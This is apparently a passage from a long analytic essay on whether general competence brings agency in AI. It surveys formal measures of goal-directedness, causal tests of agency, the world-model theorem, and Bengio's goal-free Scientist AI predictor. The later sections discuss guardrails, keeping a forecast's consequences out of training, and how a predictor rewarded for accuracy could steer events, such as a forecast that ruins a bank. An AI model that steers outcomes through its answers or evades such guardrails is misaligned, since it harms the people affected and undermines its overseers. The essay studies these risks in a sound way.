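Here π is the system's actual policy, a is the action it takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions open to it. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The set Π contains one model policy for each level of skill at achieving U, from hopeless to perfect, and each is as random as that level of skill allows. Including every level matters because a clumsy system can still have a goal. For a single choice, the model policies have the same form as the rule that turns a language model's logits into probabilities:

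$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(a, s))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, U(b, s))}$$

When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, sees cheese on the left or the right, and moves one way. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, setting β to 0.69 makes the two exponentials 2 and 0.5, so the model policy moves towards the cheese with probability 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, which matches the mouse. The average logarithm of the model's predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because consistent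 avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

The score depends heavily on which goal is tested, especially for systems that follow instructions. For example, an assistant might be told to go left or right, equally often, and always obey. If the tested goal is "be on the left", the score is 0, because that goal predicts the assistant's moves no better than chance. If the goal is "be where the instruction said", the same behaviour scores 0.69, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction among the outcomes when testing such systems.

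They also tried the measure on a small grid where a simulated agent must reach a target area without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the target was one square, but only 16.8 when it was three squares long. More policies do well at the easier task, so success there is weaker evidence of a goal. When they instead searched for the goal that best fitted the policy, the scores were between 32 and 36 for every target size, because the policy always headed for the nearest squares.

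The score measures how much evidence there is for a goal, not how sophisticated the goal-seeking is. Because it adds up over decisions, an ideal thermostat that makes one clearly correct on-or-off choice every minute would score about 1,000 in a day (1,440 × ln 2). A chess program that always found the single best move among 30 would score about 136 in a 40-move game (40 × ln 30).

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking the actions it takes, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal very little. If the system pursues an outcome that nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations tested. For the mouse, a goal of reaching cheese and a goal of reaching anything yellow would score the same until the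 tests included another yellow object, such as a lemon.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This separates agents from things that happen to produce a result. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, for example, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

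In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right but slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should start choosing left. A mechanical toy that always turns right would do just as well as the mouse on the original ice, but it would keep turning right after the change.

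Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The experimenters could make the cheese arrive regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such comparisons into an algorithm that labels each variable in a system as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that it labels the variables correctly under several assumptions, including that the agents always choose the best policy available.

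The causal test can detect goal-directed influence that nobody intended. A recommendation service might choose content to maximise clicks, as predicted by a model of its users that developers built from records of past clicks. If content shifted people's opinions in a different way, that model would change, and so would the recommendations. The test therefore counts the service's influence on opinions as goal-directed, although its designers aimed only to increase clicks.

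A thermostat by itself fails the test, because if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't count the finished policy as one, because it no longer changes.

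That verdict needs a qualification, because adding memory can turn a frozen policy that fails the causal test into one that passes it, at least for changes the system can detect. In ForkWorld, the corridor in which the "up" action sometimes moves the agent down, the agents with memory detected which version they were in after trying one arm. GPT-6 Astra likewise worked out what its actions did in ARC-AGI-3's games without any change to its weights. Neither result shows unlimited adaptability, and the ForkWorld agents had trained in both versions.

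Researchers disagree about whether the way a system was created matters to whether it is an agent. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ignore how a machine was created and ask whether its internal states make sense as beliefs about a partly hidden environment that it is trying to control. On their approach, even a machine without outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing the world, although the influence exists only in the interpretation. Such a machine would score zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, because they prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards anything it cannot affect.

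MacDermott also worked on *Discovering Agents*, which the later paper criticises. The causal test requires the modeller to say in advance which variables describe the rules of the environment and which describe events within it, so two diagrams of essentially the same mouse can lead to opposite verdicts. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Their algorithm also treats a person and a robot that share one goal as a single agent. Still, the causal test is better than the score at excluding lucky accidents, because it depends on what the system would do under conditions that haven't occurred.

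*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes a similar test for language models that run in a loop with tools. Testers would insert different kinds of error into the tools' outputs and check whether the system revises its plan to suit each one. A system that repeats the failed call shows little adaptation. Testers would also plant facts that contradict later ones and check whether the system notices. Upreti and colleagues have not yet built the benchmark, but they expect it to show that systems with equal success rates fail in different ways. A system could fail such a test because it misread the error message, so the result would reflect competence as well as agency. The same is true of the causal test, since a mouse that cannot learn about the ice cannot adapt to it.

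### Pillars and dimensions

Other accounts break agency into parts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, with three pillars: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Its suggested measures for making agents safer include confining an AI's knowledge to one field, restricting its actions and preventing it from planning far ahead. On this view, competence is part of agency, but a system that could not act or had no goals would not be an agent however much it knew. The paper's proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, depends on keeping these parts separate.

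*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and arrives at four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5.

- Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction or control. At level 2 a person must be ready to take over at any time, and at level 5 nobody oversees the system.
- Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A simulation counts for least, influence through people for more, and direct physical action for most.
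- Goal complexity rises from a single simple aim to goals that the system must divide into many competing subgoals. At level 5 the system can also generate goals of its own.
- Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, from one game to everything people can do with their minds.

They rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
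| AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A system can be more general than another without being more autonomous. ChatGPT-3.5 is two levels more general than AlphaGo but one level less autonomous. Claude is as general as ChatGPT-3.5 but more autonomous. The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four, although both language models are more general.

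These are two researchers' judgments of older systems, and an autonomy rating for a board game is hard to compare with one for traffic. The table also compares different products, so it cannot show how a single system's autonomy would change as it became more general. It does show that greater generality does not always come with greater autonomy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call all four dimensions of their framework constitutive of agency, so a system that becomes more general counts as more of an agent by definition, even if it still does nothing until someone asks. They acknowledge that not every definition they reviewed explicitly includes generality. When asking whether competence brings agency, it is better to leave generality out and look at the other three dimensions.

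Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that the components developers add to a model will affect those three. Advanced reasoning may increase autonomy and goal complexity. Memory lets a system carry out a sequence of actions over time, and without it a system is severely limited in pursuing long-term goals. Access to tools changes what the same model can affect. These are expectations rather than measurements, but they suggest that some of the additions meant to produce competence also provide the means for agency.

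### Goals of the system's own

All these accounts allow a system to be an agent while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a higher standard, drawn from theories that explain the mind through the living body. In their view, an autonomous agent must be a product of its own activity (individuality), generate its own norms or goals (normativity), and be the origin and continuing source of its interaction with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry).

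For example, a bacterium swims towards sugar and uses the energy from it to rebuild the body it swims with. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it would die without food, and no designer had to specify this.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a large language model fails the conditions of individuality and normativity and partly fails the third. Its own activity does not produce it or even directly affect it, and its goals come from elsewhere. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" that can carry out purposefully structured tasks without having a purpose. They use the word "agent" strictly because, in nature, minds grew out of the evolution of agency, not out of playing chess. In their view, calling a language model an agent implies that it is on a path towards a mind.

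Learning that continues during use would weaken one part of their case. A model that updated its weights as it worked would be directly affected by its own activity, though it would still be far from producing itself. It could come closer to doing so if it paid for and maintained its own computers.

The condition about goals is harder to apply. People did not choose to feel hunger, and they pick up many of their ambitions from parents and friends. If these goals can become a person's own, the account needs a reason why goals from training cannot become a model's own. One possible reason is that a person must eat to survive, whereas a model loses nothing by answering badly. But developers replace models that perform poorly, so a model's continued use also depends on its answers, though less directly.

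This account is a poor guide to what language models will do, though it may be right about what they are. A looped system that has misunderstood its instructions can delete a company's files whether or not it maintains itself, so the score and the causal test are more useful for predicting such behaviour.

### Four systems and their verdicts

To show how far the accounts of agency diverge, the comparison below applies them to a thermostat, a chess engine, a chat model and the same chat model in a loop with tools. Most of the classifications apply a definition to a system that its proponents do not discuss. Kenton and colleagues, for example, classify thermostats and trained policies but not chess engines or chat models.

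| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chat model | Same model in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Barely | Yes | Yes, within a conversation | Yes |
| Goal-directedness score | High for room temperature | High for winning | Depends on the outcome tested | High if it reliably finishes varied tasks |
| Causal test, system alone | No | Depends how it learns of the change | Yes, if someone tells it | Yes, if it can detect the change |
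| Causal test, with the process that made it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three pillars | Almost no intelligence | Narrow intelligence, acts only on the board | Intelligence, few affordances, uncertain goals | All three, with a goal from the user |
| Self-production and its own goals | No | No | No | No |

The chess engine is a borderline case for the causal test. If tournament organisers let bishops move like knights and nobody updates the engine, it will keep planning with ordinary bishops. If a programmer edits the rules in its code, the same search will find different moves. Whether the engine passes the test then depends on whether the edit gave the same engine new information or made it a different engine.

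Whether the chat model counts as an agent also depends on the information it has. If a user tells it that software will execute the first line of its reply as a command, a capable model will be careful about that line, and so adapt to a change in what its output does. It cannot discover such a change for itself within a single reply, but it can when it runs in a loop with tools, because the tools return the results.

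The table gives little evidence that agency appears at some level of general competence. A thermostat or a chess engine, neither of which has general competence, can qualify as an agent on the more permissive accounts, while the most general system in the table fails the strictest one. Competence still matters for the looped model, which needs it to notice an unexpected result and find another route. Once a system has a goal and a way to act, competence makes it a more effective and adaptable agent.

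### Whether intelligence shows itself only in achieving goals

One argument that competence and agency are inseparable starts from Legg and Hutter's remark that intelligence without an objective would be unobservable, since every test measures success at something.

Under MacDermott and colleagues' formula, doing well on a test counts, in a thin sense, as being goal-directed towards the test's standard. For example, a model that answers 100 true-or-false questions correctly scores 100 × ln 2, or about 69, towards the goal of giving correct answers, which is the highest possible score.

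But the examiner sets the standard. If the examiner asks for wrong answers and the model supplies them, it scores 69 towards the opposite goal. "Do what the instruction says" therefore predicts the model's behaviour better than "give correct answers", which fits only one of the two cases. Neither result shows whether the model would do anything besides answer to get a better mark, such as asking for more time or looking for the answer key. An aim that lasts for one answer and that the next instruction can reverse is far from a goal that the system carries from one situation to another.

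Researchers can also find competence in a system without watching it achieve anything. Kenneth Li and colleagues decoded the state of the Othello board from inside their transformer, showing that it held knowledge that was not explicit in its list of moves. The network gained that knowledge by being trained on an objective, but the researchers didn't have to assume that the finished network wanted anything.

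The claim therefore holds for most tests, but not as a general principle. People usually recognise intelligence by success at some task, and that success implies a goal only in the sense that there is a standard to meet, as there is when someone adds up a sum.

### Whether a body brings agency

A second argument is that an embodied system necessarily has agency. Anything that controls a body has to keep it balanced, avoid damage and find energy, so it must choose movements for their results.

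A factory arm that replays a recorded movement is a simple counterexample. It has a body and can move a car door, but if someone shifts the door by ten centimetres, the arm misses it. It fails the causal test completely. It might still get a high goal-directedness score if every door arrives in the same place, which is why the range of situations tested matters. A program that only captions video from a robot's camera is another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign an efficacy of 0 to any system that can only observe, even in a physical environment, and do not count a system as an agent if it cannot influence its surroundings.

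Someone defending the claim could say that these machines are not embodied in the relevant sense. If "embodied" means having a living body that produces and maintains itself, the claim becomes much stronger, but mostly because of the definition, since such a body already meets Barandiaran and Almendros's condition of individuality. A factory-built robot does not meet it, so under the theories behind the claim, most robots would lack this kind of agency. Barandiaran and Almendros also use the word more loosely. They say that language models have a textual embodiment in their training data and a computational one in their hardware, but still deny that the models are autonomous agents.

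One can still defend the weaker claim that a system needs some agency to be good at a wide range of physical tasks. To cope when a cup slips or a door sticks, a robot has to compare what happened with what should have happened and change its next movement. A Waymo car does this in traffic. But a text-only coding agent corrects itself in the same way, so the agency comes from feedback and correction, which are hard to avoid in a system with a body but do not require one.

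Having a body also does not determine where a system's goal comes from. V-JEPA 2's robot arm chose its movements to match a picture that people had given it, and a different picture would have led it to work towards a different result. Whether such a system pursues anything after it has matched the picture depends on its training and software.

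## Whether a world model can exist without goals

V-JEPA 2's predictor would have guided the robot arm towards the opposite picture just as readily, which suggests that a system can model the world without favouring any outcome in it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. They did not prove the reverse, that a system able to predict its environment must have goals. Some researchers hope to make AI safer by building a very capable predictor that pursues no goals, which would be impossible if prediction required them.

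### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Imagine a robot in front of a sticky door. Action A opens the door with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.3, and the robot can always shut the door and try again. Someone who knew neither number could work them out just by watching which goals the robot chooses to pursue. The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
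- The agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random.
- The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the shut door, then try B", or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate.

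If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem applies regardless of the agent's network or training.

In the proof, an observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals. To find the probability that action B opens the shut door, the observer tells the robot to try B ten times. With its first move, the robot has to commit to either the door opening at most r times or the door opening more than r times, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs.

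| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | More than r |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than r |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most r |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most r |

A perfect robot switches at r = 3. It would switch there only if B opened the door with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the observer now has a rough estimate of that probability. More attempts make the estimate more precise. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

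Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate has a limit:

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, and P̂ is the estimate. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at depth n = 51 and at most 0.033 at n = 501. Greater depth can offset a low success rate. Even if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), P can still be estimated to within 0.1 if the agent maintains that rate up to depth 501.

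For rare events, however, the error can exceed the probability itself. If P is 0.01, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.021. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned that an action goes wrong one time in a hundred, which may be what a safety engineer most wants it to know.

Real agents seldom meet a standard that covers every goal, so the researchers also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that fell short of it. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on recordings of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank with goal depth at about the rate in the formula. This is encouraging, but 20 states are very few, and nobody has yet used this method to recover the physics of a real setting,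 such as a kitchen, from a household robot.

The theorem also does not show how the agent uses its knowledge. Richens and colleagues need only the agent's choices, so their method works even when a company keeps the weights secret. But it establishes only that the choices contain enough information to simulate the environment, and the agent may never run such a simulation. The experiments on the Othello transformer, by contrast, showed that it used its record of the board.

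### Short-sighted and poorly informed agents

An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. The robot has to pick A for the best chance of opening the door at the next step, and B for the best chance of keeping it shut. It would make the same choices if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.50. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, even perfect performance on next-step goals gives no information about the size of any single probability. An agent needs a world model when it has to string several steps together, because it then has to weigh how likely each one is.

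Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. The limit is necessary for this proof because a robot that tossed a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" would succeed half the time whatever r was, and its choices would reveal nothing. The new error bound is

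$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

where m is the number of attempts, and the agent must handle goals of depth 2m + 1. With 50 attempts and P at 0.5, the bound is 0.12 for a failure rate of 0.1 and 0.18 for a failure rate of 0.4. As the failure rate approaches one half, the bound grows without limit. So an agent can't escape learning about its environment by acting randomly, though randomness makes what it has learned harder to read.

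Cifuentes also proves the same bound for an agent that cannot see the true state, even one to which all states look alike. This is possible because the goals concern the true state of the door and have no deadline. A robot that moved at random would eventually try B on the shut door ten times without noticing. Its only real decision is the first one, between "at most r" and "more than r", which it can make well only if it already has the right probability. Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent wouldn't need this knowledge if its goals concerned only what it could observe, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. We therefore learn little from the extension about robots with poor sensors and ordinary goals.

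A third result in the same paper is more useful because it relies on much simpler goals. The observer asks the robot to choose between opening the door with B once and failing to open it with B a given number of times in a row. The chance of one success is 0.3. The chance of three failures is 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, and of four failures 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, so a perfect robot chooses the failures when the number is three or fewer and the success when it is four or more. From this switch alone, the observer can tell that B's probability of opening the door is between 0.28 and 0.32. So an agent can reveal a good deal about its environment while being far less versatile than the original theorem required.

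### Why the converse does not follow

All of these results go from competence at pursuing goals to knowledge of the environment. The door shows why nobody can reverse them. Suppose that the robot knows both probabilities exactly, and let u be the value of each outcome. The advantage of action A over action B is

$$(0.8 - 0.3)\,(u_{\text{open}} - u_{\text{shut}})$$

If an open door is worth 1 and a shut one 0, A is better by 0.5. If those values are reversed, B is better by 0.5. If the two outcomes are worth the same, the difference is zero, and the robot has no reason to choose either action. The probabilities are the same in all three cases, so even a perfect model of the door doesn't determine an action without a goal.

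Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older procedures. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their own method derives a model from a policy and a goal. Each procedure needs two of the three to find the third, and a model alone determines neither a policy nor a goal.

The theorem also does not show that a general agent has goals of its own. The agent in the theorem opens the door or keeps it shut, depending on its instructions.

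This settles the question only for a world model in the abstract. Two probabilities on a sheet of paper can't do anything, but a large predictor is a trained network whose answers people read and act on, and training may have favoured some answers because of their effects. A system can in principle know things without wanting anything, but that doesn't guarantee that any practical training method will produce such a system. An accurate world model is also most of what a planner needs, since, as Richens and colleagues point out, a planner can use one to find good policies for any well-defined objective. Anyone who wants a predictor without goals therefore has to explain how to train it and how to keep it from acquiring them.

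### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to build a world model without goals comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, whose non-profit LawZero is working on it. In the 2025 proposal, he and his colleagues describe a Scientist AI with two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. Both parts represent uncertainty as probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the system to speed up research, check what other AI systems are about to do, and help build more capable AI safely.

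Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn part of the proposal into a formal argument. They first argue that ordinary training may give a language model goals without anyone intending it to. The model learns to continue text written by people with drives and agendas, so it may pick up those drives. Later training rewards it for answers that human evaluators like, and therefore for its effect on people.

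Their predictor has a different target. For a question y in context x, its answer Q should match a probability that depends only on evidence:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

The prior, P₀, assigns a probability to every possible account of how the world works before any data come in, with more for simpler accounts. Updating the prior on D, a fixed set of n observations, by Bayes' rule gives the posterior, Pₙ. The training loss is zero only when Q equals the posterior for every question. The paper calls such answers honest, meaning calibrated and free of strategy. They can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

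### Labelling statements by source

Most text consists of claims, and many claims are false, so software would label every item before training as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards would enter the data as a true statement about what the society's website said in 2025.

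Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The predictor receives the fact that the company said so and has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Suppose the probability of safety was 0.5 beforehand, and the company would make the claim with probability 0.9 if the product were safe and 0.8 if it were not. The claim then raises the probability of safety only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53. A model that treated the sentence as fact would put it at 1. An ordinary language model would estimate how people tend to continue such a sentence, rather than the probability that the product is safe.

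Most topics offer few direct measurements, so the predictor might never learn to judge claims about them. To prevent this, a second model, the Explainer, proposes possible causes for each communication act. When someone asserts a claim, one of those causes must be that the claim is true. The predictor gives that cause a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well the cause helps explain the rest of the data. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour explanations based on facts, because one fact, such as a drug's side effect, can account for thousands of reports by patients and doctors.

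The same labelling is meant to keep human drives out of the predictor. The predictor treats a plea not to be shut down, in a novel or on a forum, as evidence about the writer, and training no longer rewards it for producing similar pleas. But the paper specifies what the labelling must achieve without providing a working method, and it supports the claim about factual explanations with informal reasoning. The predictor also couldn't start from an existing language model, so a full test would require training a large network from scratch.

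### Why consequences never serve as reward

The predictor can answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, but the design does not allow those consequences to be used to train it, a restriction the researchers call consequence invariance. The loss, the rule for adjusting the weights and the choice between saved versions of the network may depend only on the fixed data and the prior. If people record what happened after an answer, the record can enter a larger dataset for a new round of training, but only as one more observation to explain.

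They also express it as a symmetry: if the past makes two futures equally likely, swapping them should make no difference to training. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor that fully respected the symmetry could not steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5 from the mirrored positions. It could steer the number towards 0, though, since 0 is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges that the symmetry therefore rules out many hidden aims but not all. The symmetry also applies more strictly to training than to a partly trained predictor, whose errors needn't be symmetrical.

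### What the safety argument assumes

A predictor might acquire a harmful aim by accident, even though nothing rewarded one. The paper's main theorem concerns this risk. Before releasing an answer, software called a guardrail asks the predictor how much the answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if the harm would become much more likely in spite of the guardrail. Since the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, a dangerous predictor has to underestimate the harm, usually many times over. The theorem states that

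$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

To define R, the researchers sort randomly initialised predictors into bands with similar losses. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

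Given these definitions, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. The argument depends on whether both numbers are small. For R, the researchers imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't rely on independence.

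Independence is the weak point, because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 moments because of that one mistake. The researchers would reply that such a mistake raises the loss, that nothing in training pushes the predictor towards it, and that the theorem does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated errors. But a single false belief can produce errors that look coordinated even when the predictor has no aim. Nobody has measured R or C for a real network. The researchers suggest trying to refute a claimed value by searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses, but accept that a failed search would not prove that none exist.

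The posterior must also reflect the relevant hazards, which it can't do if the data contain no sign of them. Nobody can have chosen the data or the prior to steer the result. And the network might contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. The Explainer reduces this problem by making the predictor assign probabilities to explicit reasons, but that doesn't help with knowledge the network can't put into words.

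### Predictions that influence what they predict

A forecast can change the thing it is about. Suppose that a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of q makes some customers withdraw their money and raises the chance to 0.1 + 0.6q. If the predictor's operators publish 10%, the true chance becomes 16%, and if they publish 16%, it becomes about 20%. Only one published number stays correct:

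$$q = 0.1 + 0.6q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.25$$

A fixed point is a forecast that is still right after people have reacted to it. To find one, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate what would happen if its operators published a given number. The surrounding software then searches for a number that matches the resulting estimate.

Some situations have more than one correct forecast. Suppose a bank's customers mostly ignore any forecast of failure below 50%, which leaves the chance of failure at 20%, but panic at anything higher, which raises it to 99%. Forecasts of 20% and 99% would both be correct. If the score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens (1 for failure, 0 for survival), the average error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the lower forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the higher one. A system rewarded for accuracy after publication would therefore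 do better by announcing 99%, which would almost certainly ruin the bank, even though nobody had told the system to harm anyone. This is the clearest reason for keeping the consequences of forecasts out of training.

In the proposed design, the surrounding software chooses between the two. It must follow explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. There may also be no fixed point. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a jam if the forecast is below 50%, but a 20% chance if the forecast is higher, because drivers stay away. Then no published number is right, and the software can release the least inaccurate number or nothing.

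The 2025 proposal had another remedy, which was to ask what would happen if the predictor didn't exist or had no effect. For the first bank, the answer would be 10%. This avoids steering, but the number is wrong as soon as anyone publishes it. Under both remedies, forecasts can still influence events, but training no longer rewards that influence, and code outside the network makes any choice between outcomes.

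### Answers as actions

A more general objection is that an oracle, a system that only answers questions, acts through its text. If an oracle recommends a drug, doctors may prescribe it and the oracle may then receive questions about the results. Its answers are then actions that affect its later inputs, even if its designers don't call them actions. Legg and Hutter's framework would count the oracle as an agent, as it would almost anything that responds to inputs.

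Having an effect is different from choosing something for the sake of that effect. A barometer influences how many people carry umbrellas, but it doesn't choose its readings for that purpose. Bengio and colleagues can reply that the same is true of a predictor whose answers depend only on its data and the question. Their predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a plan that spans several days harder to carry out.

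The causal test complicates this reply because the bank forecast would pass it, since the fixed point moves when customers react differently. But the change serves only to keep the forecast correct. A predictor would reveal a further aim if it consistently skewed its numbers towards one outcome, such as the bank's survival, even if this made them less accurate. The objection is right that no answer is neutral in its effects, but it doesn't show that every source of answers is trying to achieve something.

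Memory could still bring the problem back. Software that stores past exchanges and includes them in each new question gives the whole system a history, even if the network has none. The paper allows for such a history when judging harm. Adding memory is the most obvious way to make the predictor more useful over weeks of work, but it also removes one of the protections against long plans.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

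Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little work. For the sticky door, a program would use the predictor to estimate how likely the door is to open after A and after B, then carry out the action with the higher probability. With more actions and more steps, the search takes a lot of computation, but the principle is the same as in V-JEPA 2's robot arm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a complete system may be agentic even when the predictor inside it is not.

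The researchers argue that their predictor would keep all the abilities of an ordinary language model, because a user could recover that model's predictions by asking how likely each possible next word is in a given document. A user could therefore also have the predictor imitate the writers whose drives the labelling was meant to keep out.

Lu and Bengio answer that the agency would at least be visible. They describe an external scaffold that receives a goal and proposes to install a patch for a software flaw. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Fixed rules then allow the patch, refer it to a person or block it. An auditor can read the goal and the rules, which nobody can yet do reliably with a goal encoded in billions of weights.

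This is a good answer to the worry that a system might develop aims that nobody gave it. It does little to stop a person who removes the guardrail and supplies a harmful aim, and the paper's guarantees don't cover misuse. A predictor without goals may even help such a person, since it would forecast the results of a plan to cause a blackout just as it would for a plan to prevent one.

### Learning that needs chosen experiments

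A predictor trained on fixed data has never chosen what to try, like the carried kitten in Held and Hein's experiment, and observation alone can't settle questions such as what turns on the hallway light. If every general system has to experiment, and only an agent can experiment, then a predictor without goals could never be fully general.

The 2025 proposal's answer is that probabilities are enough to design an experiment. Suppose a motion sensor and a switch are equally likely explanations of the hallway light. Walking in and using the switch, as everybody else does, would teach nothing, because both explanations predict light. Walking in without touching the switch would show which explanation is right, so that experiment provides one bit of information. A program can calculate the expected information from each of many possible experiments, and a person can carry out the most informative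 one.

The reply works for experiments that people can list and carry out. It brings back a small amount of agency, because something has to choose the most informative experiment, and on a power grid that might be switching the grid off. The design would put that choice in the scaffold and have the guardrail check it. Speed is a harder problem, because a player of ARC-AGI-3 learns from hundreds of quick actions, each of which depends on the last, and a committee could not approve them one at a time. Richens and colleagues expect that agents in environments too complex to model in advance will need to do some learning on the spot, and that how fast they can interact will limit how fast they learn.

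The predictor could use new results without retraining by taking them in through its context, as a language model does. But its weights must not adapt to the effects of its own answers, which excludes the kind of continual learning that Sutton wants. Whether a predictor can match human competence under this restriction depends on how far notes and context can replace that learning, and nobody has run an experiment that would show this.

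### Commercial pressure

Agents might still outcompete a workable predictor in the market. The debate over tools and agents predates today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised AI safety researchers for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He proposed "tool AI" instead, with the example of Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it.

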